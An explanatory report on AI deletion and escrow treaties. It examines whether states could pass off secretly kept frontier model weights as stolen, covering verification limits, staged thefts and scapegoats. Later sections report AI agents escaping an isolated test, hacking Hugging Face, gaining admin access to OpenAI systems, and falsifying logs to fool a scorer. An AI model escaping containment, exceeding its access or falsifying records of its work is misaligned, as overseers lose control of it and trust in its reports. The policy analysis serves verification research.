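# Claimed theft as cover for keeping frontier AI weights under a deletion treaty

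## What would a treaty on deleting AI models ask for, and can deletion be proved?

A deletion treaty for artificial intelligence (AI) would oblige states to erase their most dangerous AI models, or to lock them away so that no government could use them on its own. No such treaty is in force. The main difficulty would be telling whether a surviving copy had been stolen or secretly kept. Suppose a state certifies that it has erased a model, and two years later the model turns up on computers abroad. The state says that hackers must have taken a copy before the erasure. That may well be true, but a state that had secretly kept a copy would say the same thing. How well this excuse works depends on what the treaty demands and what inspectors can check.

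### Weights and their copies

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model does its tasks well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in a model at hundreds of billions to trillions. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far smarter than people.

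Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the work that produced it. Running a trained model, called inference, takes much less hardware than training. A frontier model is one near the highest capability reached at the time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, says that training one takes roughly 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), while running it takes a single cluster of a few GPUs. So a state that hid a copy would not need to hide a giant data centre too.

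The weights are a digital file, so even a copy of a copy is exact and works as well as the original. The owner still has the file after someone copies it, so nothing goes missing to reveal the copying. Copying is also easy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models (those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download) at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending a terabyte over a network link of 10 gigabits per second takes a little over 13 minutes.

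Many copies of a frontier model's weights exist before anyone thinks of hiding one. Barnett points out that developers normally train such a model as many instances on different hardware and save numerous checkpoints, or snapshots of the weights, along the way. He gives no count, but an invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 chips and each full set of weights occupies 100 of them. The run then holds 100 sets at any moment. If the developer also saves a checkpoint every six hours for 90 days, that adds 360 files, and the last few dozen may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

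Deploying a model creates more copies of its weights. Barnett doesn't discuss this, but it follows from how inference works. Every group of chips that answers users' requests has to hold the weights in its own memory, and it loads them from nearby storage. Operators also keep backups and may make compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. A developer that sincerely wanted to erase a model would first have to find all these copies, and might miss some.

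A treaty could deal with these copies in two ways. A deletion clause would require a party to erase every copy of certain models. An escrow clause (also called sequestration) would allow one copy to be kept, under seal or in shared custody, and forbid all others. Governments might find escrow easier to accept because they could reopen the model if safety research later made it usable, whereas deletion would waste the investment. Both clauses pose much the same verification problem, since inspectors can't tell from a sealed copy whether the party has another.

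Either clause would also need to define "the model" to include checkpoints, compressed versions and versions with some further training. Otherwise a party could legally keep a close copy of the banned model. As worded here, neither clause would cover distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, because distillation copies abilities but not weights.

### What the published proposals require

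The text by Scher and colleagues is a full draft treaty with commentary, built around a coalition led by the United States and China. It limits training by the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP but below the bans would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

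Existing models would stay in use, though many exceed the compute limit for new training. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from the American company OpenAI. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Because many of these have openly released weights, they consider it "not feasible to prevent people from using them", but they think states could prevent large modifications. The draft's post-training limit is meant to do this, and would keep existing models roughly as they are.

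Scher and colleagues justify a limit below what states already have by citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty, which made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Their own draft adopts such a limit but leaves out the scrapping. This is probably sensible, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a navy can break up a ship while its rivals watch.

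Their second reason is that they want states to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. After that point, a treaty has to control inference as well as training, and inference is much harder to control. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so the treaty works mainly through hardware. The summary covers all fifteen articles and mentions no duty to delete an existing model.

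Two provisions are relevant to deletion, but neither explicitly requires it. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice, during which the treaty's governing bodies may take steps to ensure that it does not retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Those steps could conceivably include taking away weights, but MIRI does not say so. Article IV requires a party that discovers an illegal training run to report and halt it, but does not specify what should happen to the weights the run has already produced.

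Explicit deletion clauses are hard to find in other proposals from 2025 and 2026. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions "rolling back AI capabilities" as an example in its research questions on international agreements, but gives no detail. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes auditing models above a computation threshold and pausing development when a model poses unacceptable risk, but a pause leaves the existing weights in place.

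Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, come nearer in one respect, since they want regulators to turn from hardware to the weights themselves. They would sort models into legal tiers by a risk score:

R = α · log₁₀(C) + β · D + γ · A

Here C is the computational scale, D is the sensitivity of the data and A is an index of the model's autonomy, while α, β and γ set how much each one counts. Monitors would check compliance partly through zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. That could work for a model that a state presents for audit, but not for a copy it never mentions.

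The closest thing to a deletion clause is in an older draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its parties would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP. Banning possession implies that states must delete the models they already have. By Scher and colleagues' count, the ban would have covered something like 50 to 100 models in mid-2025, including some that anybody could download. The draft has no procedure or deadline for erasing them, no certificate of erasure and no rule on what inspectors should look at. Its monitoring article deals with large concentrations of hardware.

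Some analysts think governments should not negotiate such limits for now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that American and Chinese officials should exchange technical practices rather than aim for a binding treaty. They also reject industry analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the two governments define red lines on model theft and other issues, because they think this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase of talks.

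In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they planned to share testing methods in a dialogue tied to the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen. According to a fuller text of that report on ChinaTechNews.com, President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. None of these reports mentions a duty to delete or seal a model.

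### Can anyone show that every copy is gone?

Barnett argues that proving deletion may be infeasible, even for a state that really has deleted everything. His argument concerns models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, help build a model that could, or become capable of causing one after modification. Suppose a developer has trained such a model and other states know about it. The developer's government announces that the model no longer exists, and its rivals want proof.

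Software is easy to copy. A model's weights fit in one file of about a terabyte, and anyone with access could have duplicated it at any time since training. Training also spread copies over many chips and checkpoints, so there was never a single original for inspectors to follow.

Barnett finds that tamper-proof logs recording every copy made during training would not be enough to prove deletion, because someone might still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which reads secrets from a chip's physical traces, such as its power use. The developer could do this to its own hardware much more easily than a foreign spy could. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion "is an unsolved problem". He recommends monitoring the developer's inference and watching for weights that leave its facilities, but adds that even this may fail, because the weights may have left before the monitoring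 began.

Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. Weights are small and easy to copy, and training scatters them widely. These are plain facts about how developers work. The side-channel step is more speculative, because Barnett supports it with one work from 2022 and describes no case in which anyone extracted a frontier model that way. That step matters only for future models trained under supervision from the first day. If a model was trained before the treaty existed, there are no treaty logs to defeat, and the simpler steps are enough.

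An inspection can't prove that a state has deleted every copy of a model. Suppose inspectors confirm that a disk holds the banned model, watch a technician overwrite it, and then see the disk shredded. They know that this copy is gone, but they have learned nothing about any others, because a state with a second disk in a safe would have let them watch exactly the same thing. Barnett leaves this step out, though it fits his argument.

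A little probability makes the point sharper. Let *p* be the probability, before the inspection, that the state has a hidden copy, and let *q* be the chance that the inspection would find such a copy if it existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that a hidden copy exists becomes

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

When inspectors only look at disks that the state hands over, *q* is zero and the formula gives *p*, so their suspicion should stay the same. Searching places they choose themselves can lower it, by an amount that depends on *q*. In a hypothetical case where they start with a 20% suspicion, a search with a 5% chance of finding a hidden copy would lower that to about 19% if it found nothing. A search with a 50% chance would lower it to about 11%. Even 5% may be too high an estimate for finding an object that fits in a coat pocket somewhere in a large country.

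Physical goods are easier to check because inspectors can often count them from the source. The MIRI draft relies on this for chips. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Monitors can therefore estimate how many chips should exist and ask about any that are missing. Under the draft, even a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Copies of a file can't be counted this way, because making one uses up nothing that inspectors could have counted beforehand. An inspector who has seen 460 copies destroyed can't know whether there was another.

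Other work on AI verification is more hopeful and at first sight contradicts Barnett. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, which tap network traffic or measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

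Most of the apparent disagreement arises because they want to verify different things. Baker and colleagues deal with the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, which leaves traces in hardware, electricity and traffic. A copy of a model's weights on a disconnected drive leaves no such traces. It needs no AI chips until somebody decides to run it, and even then it may need only a few. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster with up to the capacity of 16 H100s (a common NVIDIA chip for AI) could stay outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, but Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

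The three methods that depend on people still apply, since somebody has to make the hidden copy and somebody has to know where it is. But these methods, too, are less effective against a hidden copy than against a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. A secret data centre needs builders, engineers and a power supply, while a hidden drive might need three or four trusted people.

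A state that secretly kept a copy could still be found out. One of those people might defect, a foreign intelligence service might find the copy by luck, or the state might use the model in a way that others recognise. But no evidence can show that no copy exists, so a state that has honestly deleted everything has no way to clear itself. Finding a copy would prove that the deletion was incomplete or came too late. It wouldn't yet prove who kept the copy, or whether anyone had kept one before a thief took it.

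## How does a claim of theft hide a kept copy?

A claim of theft gives other governments an innocent explanation for a surviving copy. The party making the claim only has to make theft plausible enough that its accusers can't be sure it kept the copy deliberately. No published work on AI treaties appears to examine this excuse closely, so its effect has to be worked out from first principles, with invented numbers as illustrations.

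### Four situations that look alike

By the deletion deadline, the party has either erased every copy of the weights or secretly kept one. In either case, a thief may or may not have a copy. Suppose inspectors have watched the party destroy every copy it declared.

| Situation | Who still has a copy | What inspectors see at the deadline | What may surface later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party deleted everything, no theft | Nobody | Destruction of all declared copies | Nothing |
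| Party deleted everything, thief took a copy | The thief | Destruction of all declared copies | The thief's copy |
| Party kept a copy, no theft | The party | Destruction of all declared copies | The party's copy |
| Party kept a copy, thief took another | Both | Destruction of all declared copies | Either copy, or both |

At the deadline, inspectors see the same thing whether a party deleted every copy and nobody stole one, kept a copy, or lost one to a thief and deleted the rest. If the model later surfaces, they can rule out only the first case. They still can't tell a party that kept a copy from an honest victim of theft, because a kept file and a stolen file can contain exactly the same numbers. Other evidence, such as who rented the computers the model ran on, may help tell them apart.

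The hardest case for inspectors is a party that keeps a copy and also suffers a real theft, because its claim of theft is then true. The party can show real traces of the break-in, and if the stolen copy surfaces, the trail will lead to the thief. But even solid proof of a theft doesn't show that the party deleted its own copies.

A forgotten backup fits none of the four cases neatly. The party didn't mean to cheat, but it still has a copy that the clause required it to erase. If that copy leaks, the party may sincerely blame a thief for a file that came from its own backup.

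### How much suspicion a discovery justifies

A surfaced model is still evidence against the party. Its strength depends largely on how likely a theft was in the first place.

Let *c* be the chance, before anything surfaces, that the party kept a copy, *t* the chance that a thief took one, and *s* the chance that a given surviving copy surfaces. Assume for now that keeping and theft are independent, and that each copy surfaces independently of the other.

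If the party kept a copy, the model stays out of sight only if that copy stays hidden, which has probability 1 − s, and no stolen copy surfaces, which has probability 1 − ts. The chance that the model surfaces, given a kept copy, is therefore 1 − (1 − s)(1 − ts).

When inspectors don't know whether the party kept a copy, the chance that nothing surfaces is (1 − cs)(1 − ts). Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the party kept a copy once the model has surfaced:

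P(kept | surfaced) = c[1 − (1 − s)(1 − ts)] / [1 − (1 − cs)(1 − ts)]

Suppose that c is 10%, s is 50%, and there are 2,000 treaty parties, of which 200 keep a copy. The table counts the parties whose models surface, first where theft is rare and then where it is common.

| Parties whose model surfaces | Theft chance 2% | Theft chance 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a copy, no theft | 98 | 70 |
| Kept a copy, thief took another | 3 | 45 |
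| Honest victims | 18 | 270 |
| Total | 119 | 385 |
| Share that kept a copy | 85% | 30% |

A surfaced model is almost conclusive evidence of bad faith when theft is rare, but much weaker evidence when theft is common. If theft is common, about 70% of surfaced models come from honest victims, so an accuser who assumed bad faith would usually be wrong. The probability of bad faith is still about 30%, three times the 10% that the inspectors started with.

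Even if every party had certainly lost a copy to a thief, the evidence would slightly raise the probability that a party had also kept a copy. The formula gives an increase from 10% to 14%, because a party that kept a copy leaves two in the world, while an honest victim leaves one.

A cheating party therefore gains from anything that makes theft look common. It doesn't need to show that anyone stole its own weights, because news of thefts from other laboratories also raises other governments' estimate of *t*. A laboratory with weak security has a better excuse than one with strong security, so the treaty unfortunately rewards weak security. How often frontier models are actually stolen is a separate question.

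The example also assumes that kept and stolen copies are equally likely to surface. A careful government might leave its copy on a disconnected drive, while a thief uses or sells the stolen one. If a kept copy had only a 10% chance of surfacing and a stolen one still had 50%, the answer at the higher theft rate would fall from 30% to about 15%. Finding a copy would then be weak evidence that the party had kept one, because inspectors would seldom find a well-hidden copy.

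The assumption that theft and keeping a copy are independent is harder to defend. A government that learns a rival has stolen its model may decide that it can't do without the model, so the theft gives it a motive to keep a copy. (Whether an honest party would still have good reasons to delete depends on the payoffs.) Suppose 24% of parties whose models are stolen keep a copy, compared with 4% of other parties. With a 30% chance of theft, the overall rate of keeping is still 10%, but the chance that a surfaced model points to a kept copy rises from 30% to 37%.

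Temptation also makes proof of theft a weaker defense. If keeping and theft were independent, firm proof that a thief had taken a copy would lower the figure to the 14% above. With these tempted parties it stays at 32%, because proof of the theft supports the party's excuse but also shows that it had a motive to keep a copy.

Keeping a copy and having one stolen may also be linked for other reasons. A party that keeps a copy gives thieves something to steal after the deadline, and a badly run laboratory is more likely both to lose files to intruders and to overlook its own backups. But a government planning to keep a model for its military value would probably guard it well. A positive link still seems more likely, so the simple formula probably makes the excuse look somewhat better than it is.

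### When to make the claim

A party can report a theft before the treaty takes effect, when it certifies deletion, or only after the model has surfaced. The timing affects how believable the claim is and how much it harms the party.

A claim made before the treaty takes effect is the most believable, because nobody has yet found a copy that needs explaining. If other governments fully accept the claim, the later discovery of a copy raises their suspicion only from 10% to 14% in the independent case. A government that hasn't decided whether to cheat could make such a claim to keep the option open.

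But an early claim has immediate drawbacks. The party admits to poor security while its computer logs are fresh and its staff are available for questioning, and a false story has to withstand scrutiny for years. Other governments may also refuse to sign a deletion clause if they believe a thief will keep what they are about to give up.

Existing law already creates a record of some early thefts. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a lawyers' guide, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (the EU's category for the most powerful ones) have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the unauthorised removal of weights. They must meet that deadline even if some information is missing, and must record that it is missing.

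California's rule leaves a larger gap. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, large developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that kills or injures no one might therefore leave no official report in California, and the lack of a report would prove little about whether the theft happened.

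At the deletion date, a party can attach a claim of theft to its certificate. It might declare that it has erased all its own copies but that intruders stole one in the spring. The certificate then remains consistent with any copy that surfaces later, which helps honest victims and cheats alike. A vaguer claim, that the party can't rule out a theft, is easy to make but gives the other parties almost no information, since every developer could say the same.

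Claiming theft on the day of deletion is risky because inspectors are already on site and can investigate, and the other parties have a reason to delay erasing their own models. For ambiguous signs of a violation, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly burdensome responses, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then more intrusive checks, temporary pauses of computing clusters and partial penalties. An unexplained theft reported that day could reasonably start this process.

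A party that secretly keeps a copy risks least by waiting to claim theft until the model surfaces. If nobody finds the copy, the party never has to admit to a security failure. If somebody does, it can fit its story to the facts already known, including the version of the model and the country where it turned up.

Under a deletion clause, a party that claims theft has to date it before the deletion, because deleted weights can't be stolen. If investigators can show that the copy left the party's computers after the deadline, the theft claim becomes an admission that the party still had the weights at that point.

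A late claim also raises the question of why the party said nothing earlier. Baker and colleagues consider how to decide whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame for a violation. They reason that a provider or host government should usually notice a violation on its own computers or territory before international inspectors do, so a failure to report it could be a sign of complicity. The same reasoning applies to theft only to the extent that victims notice thefts.

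Honest victims may often fail to notice a theft. In a survey of how AI could change cyber conflict, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) observes that intruders can be stealthy and that digital activity is hard to observe directly. Suppose that honest victims notice and promptly report half of all thefts, while parties that kept a copy always stay silent until it surfaces. At the 30% theft rate, 135 of the 270 honest victims in the table would have reported the theft before a copy surfaced. Of the 250 parties that claimed theft only afterward, 115, or 46%, would have kept a copy. Silence is therefore evidence against a party, but far from proof. If governments treated late claims as suspicious, parties that kept a copy would also have more reason to claim theft early.

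### Staged thefts and other culprits

The party could also stage a theft instead of only claiming one. Its own operators could break into its servers, copy the weights to a machine abroad and leave traces that point to a foreign group. Inspectors would then find real signs of an intrusion, and the party would control the supposedly stolen copy.

Lohn describes several features of cyber conflict that would help a government pass off a kept copy as a stolen one. Governments already route attacks through other countries and use criminals as proxies, some of whom may work for the state by day. An attacker could also have an AI system write its tools in another group's style to incriminate that group, which is known as a false-flag operation. Identifying the attacker can take months or years, and public anger may have faded by then.

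The cost of staging a theft would not deter a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on subverting verification, and a staged theft would cost a tiny fraction of that. The number of people involved is a greater danger to the party. Besides the few who know about the hidden copy, a staged theft needs hackers, rented servers and somebody to approve the plan. Lohn notes that clues such as motive, ownership of the attack infrastructure and leaders' communications could remain even if an AI carried out the whole attack.

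A party could avoid having to stage a theft by giving its copy to a friendly government or company before the deletion deadline. Inspectors could then search every building in the country without finding it. If the model were later found with the recipient, the party could claim that the recipient or a hacker had stolen it.

Barnett considers weights that have been shared with a small group rather than posted publicly online. He thinks authorities might be able to stop them spreading further, but that checking whether anyone had made more copies would be extremely difficult. The party would face uncertainty too, because the friend holding its copy might sell the model, lose it to real thieves or threaten to reveal the arrangement. If a treaty banned only possession, a party that had handed over its last copy might also be able to argue that it was no longer in breach, which is a good reason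 to ban transfers as well.

A party that blames a rogue employee admits that the copy came from inside but denies that the government knew. This can be believable. Lohn points out that insiders need less technical skill than outside hackers because they already have access, and that they may be disgruntled, paid by a foreign state or careless.

Baker and colleagues list determining whether a government backed a company's violation as an open problem in verification, and again suggest reporting as a partial solution. A government looks more innocent if it exposes an employee before anyone else finds the copy, but it could have prepared a scapegoat in advance. The scapegoat could reveal the plan, unless he has fled or died.

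By 2026 a party could even blame the model for the theft. In July, OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). Attacking another company's computers isn't the same as a model taking its own weights, but Barnett expects that future systems may be able to copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. The California State Assembly's analysis of the state's AI bill also includes a model's "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its account of catastrophic risk.

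If the party claimed that the model escaped on its own, investigators would have no thief to find and question. But the claim would alarm other governments, which might conclude that the party could not safely hold any advanced model and demand much closer supervision of the ones it had left.

### What changes under escrow

An escrow clause lets one copy survive under seal, which may make the excuse of theft harder to use. Inspectors can check that the seal is unbroken and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one they recorded when the party deposited it. If the fingerprints match, the sealed file is the one they received.

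Inspectors still can't tell whether other copies exist, because the vault looks the same in all four situations. A sealed copy does let them check whether a file that surfaces is the same model, which they couldn't do if the copy had been deleted. But a match wouldn't show whether the file was kept or stolen.

Escrow also removes the limit on when a claimed theft could have happened. An honest party that deleted its weights would have nothing left to steal, but a deposited file still exists, so a party can claim that thieves stole it from the vault long after the deadline. It can also blame the custodian, or a rival that shares custody.

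Better hardware might make a false claim of theft less believable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that enforces custody of weights, which could support verifiable commitments about where a model runs and who can access it. The paper also calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. MIRI thinks monitoring every copy of a deployed model may be feasible if a small number of data centres can secure the weights against theft. Neither idea would help with a copy removed before the protection was in place.

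A claim of theft also gives the depositor a reason to ask for its model back. It can argue that a thief is now running the model while the lawful owner's copy is locked away, and that it needs the model to study the threat or defend itself. A party that invented the theft could make the same argument that an honest victim might make.

Treaty law gives the argument some support. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how states might leave an AI agreement. Some arms treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, let a party withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows withdrawal in rare cases after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks one likely ground for withdrawal would be that a state outside the agreement had gained a realistic chance to develop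 more advanced AI than its members. A theft by such a state would come close to meeting that description.

The other parties could reply that the Vienna Convention's rule applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and that negotiators who had discussed the theft of weights could hardly claim not to have foreseen it. Even an explicit withdrawal clause might not settle the matter. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

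Timing would also cause disputes. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, partly because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. This would give members time to respond while an outsider was still building one. A thief who already has the weights needs no new data centre, so a depositor would say that four months was far too long.

Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If leaders believed a claim of theft, they would be more inclined to abandon the agreement, whether or not the theft was real.

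A party that has secretly kept a copy of the model would still gain a good deal from getting the sealed one back. While the model is in escrow, any sign that the party is using it is evidence of a breach. Once the party has permission to run the returned file, nobody can tell whether it is running that file or the hidden copy.

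## How believable is it that a frontier model was stolen?

A false claim of theft is only as believable as a real theft would be. Nobody can measure the chance of theft, but past leaks, what experts know about laboratory security and a public failure at OpenAI give some idea of it.

### The public record

The best-known leak of weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download, and Meta could not recall them. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It cites LLaMA and a leak that the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

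Meta had shared LLaMA's weights with outsiders before the leak, so the leak is weak evidence about how well a company can guard weights it shares with nobody. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

That clean record is too short to show whether thefts are rare. As a rough illustration, if five laboratories have each held closed frontier weights for four years, that makes 20 laboratory-years without a known theft. Even if each laboratory had a 14% chance every year of suffering a theft that became public, a record this clean would still occur about one time in 20 (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05). Some victims never notice a theft or have no duty to report it, and if only half of all thefts became public, a true rate of 28% a year would fit the record just as well. The record is also consistent with a rate close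 to zero.

### What else people call model theft

American politicians often use "theft" more loosely. A bill in Congress called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is about distillation, in which the distiller works only from answers the model gives through its public interface. As Sokhansanj explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), this involves no break-in and no download of weights.

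In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three American security agencies warned of similar campaigns by six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

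For a deletion treaty, the important difference is whether each act could put an exact copy of the banned weights into somebody else's hands.

| Act | What the taker gets | Could it explain an exact copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The whole model, to run anywhere | Yes |
| Distillation | Another model with some of the same abilities | No |
| Theft of trade secrets | Code, designs or training methods | Only if the haul includes the weights |
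| Unauthorised access to a running model | Answers, until the owner blocks the account | No |

Trade secrets are much easier to take out of a company than weights. RAND points out that a model's architecture (its structure before training begins) is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and that many more employees need to know it. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights. So a proven case of industrial espionage at an AI company shows that somebody wanted its secrets, but not that they took the weights.

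Distillation can't explain a model that surfaces with exactly the banned weights. But reports of distillation may still help a cheat, because people who have read for months about "stolen" American models will find another theft easy to believe.

The distillation campaigns are slight evidence against weight theft by the same firms, because a laboratory that could run Claude on its own chips would have less reason to manage thousands of fake accounts. This shouldn't count for much, since a firm might hold an old model's weights and still want to distil a newer one, and someone else may have stolen weights. If Anthropic's account is right, the campaigns also show that some competitors want Claude's abilities badly enough to use fraud.

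### Who could break in?

Thieves have a clear motive to steal weights, because they can then run a model without paying to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with an existing model.

RAND sorts defences into five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and Level 5 should withstand the operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

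These levels rest largely on expert judgement. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and averaged their views of what each kind of attacker could do. For most attack methods, the researchers also looked for real cases in which the method had worked against some digital system. This gave them good grounds for thinking that the methods work, but it doesn't show that anyone has used them to steal a frontier model.

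The level of security also affects what a party can plausibly say about a theft. A laboratory at Level 2 can blame almost anybody and needn't name a culprit. At Level 4, the only plausible outside thieves are a few states, and even they would need unusual luck. A false claim of theft therefore amounts to accusing one of those states, which would have good reason to contest it.

Outsiders have trouble judging which security level a laboratory has reached. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly reveal everything about their defences. In 2024 its researchers thought adequate security would need far more investment than developers seemed likely to make. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* ranked protection against the strongest states among the hardest problems in the field.

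The size of model weights gives them some natural protection against theft. RAND assumed that frontier models would fill terabytes and keep growing, which would make unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that heavy compression makes it feasible for a thief to sneak weights out of a data centre.

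Suppose a thief can slip 10 gigabytes a day past the monitors. Removing a one-terabyte model would take 100 days, or 10 days if the thief first compressed it to a tenth of its size. A thief can also tolerate slow unpacking, which would be a nuisance to a company serving millions of customers. File size is therefore a weaker reason to doubt a theft claim than it was in 2024.

### Could a model leak itself?

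The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, gave some support to the excuse that a model took its own weights. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, each a separate run of a model, found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack.

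The agents also probed OpenAI's own internal networks from July 13 to 19 and gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they also reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's systems.

Nothing in these accounts shows that any weights left OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents taking credentials, private code and evaluation data, but not weights. Two of the evaluation files were 16 and 731 megabytes, both less than a thousandth of a terabyte. However, OpenAI's summary doesn't explicitly say that no weights were taken.

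The outside investigators can't settle the question, because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that determining the extent of the security compromise and confirming OpenAI's own claims were out of scope. The commentary *…but have the weights left the server?* urged people to demand that OpenAI show that no copy was running elsewhere, though its author thought it fairly unlikely that one was. OpenAI could publish evidence that makes an escape look improbable, but proving that no copy exists anywhere would be as hard for it as for a state that has deleted a model.

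The incident makes it easier to believe that a developer could be honestly unaware of a theft. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the event. On July 17, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. A developer that had lost its weights in a similar way might sincerely deny it.

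Logs may be of limited help in checking a claim that a model escaped. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record by appearing to run one command while running another. These were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. But a party could point to such tricks to explain why its logs contain no sign of an escape.

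OpenAI's clean-up also shows how hard it is to find every copy of a model, even for a company searching its own computers in an emergency. By July 23 OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family mainly responsible. It then identified another, low-traffic checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

There are also good reasons to doubt a claim that a model leaked itself. The agents in July were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored, and METR doesn't describe them trying to copy themselves. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board, which gave investigators a detailed record to examine. A party that blamed its model but had no such record would need to explain why. An escaped model would also need chips to run on, and someone might notice the charges for using them.

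A claim of theft may soon be easier to believe. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, expects that by about February 2027 frontier agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", a hidden operation that they keep running inside an AI company. That would create a different problem for a treaty, because a party could certify in good faith that it had deleted a model that was still running on the party's own chips.

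A party could possibly explain a leak by blaming its own system, but there has been no confirmed case so far of a frontier model exfiltrating its own weights. The July incident did confirm that agents can escape a test, attack other companies and go unnoticed for days. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing.

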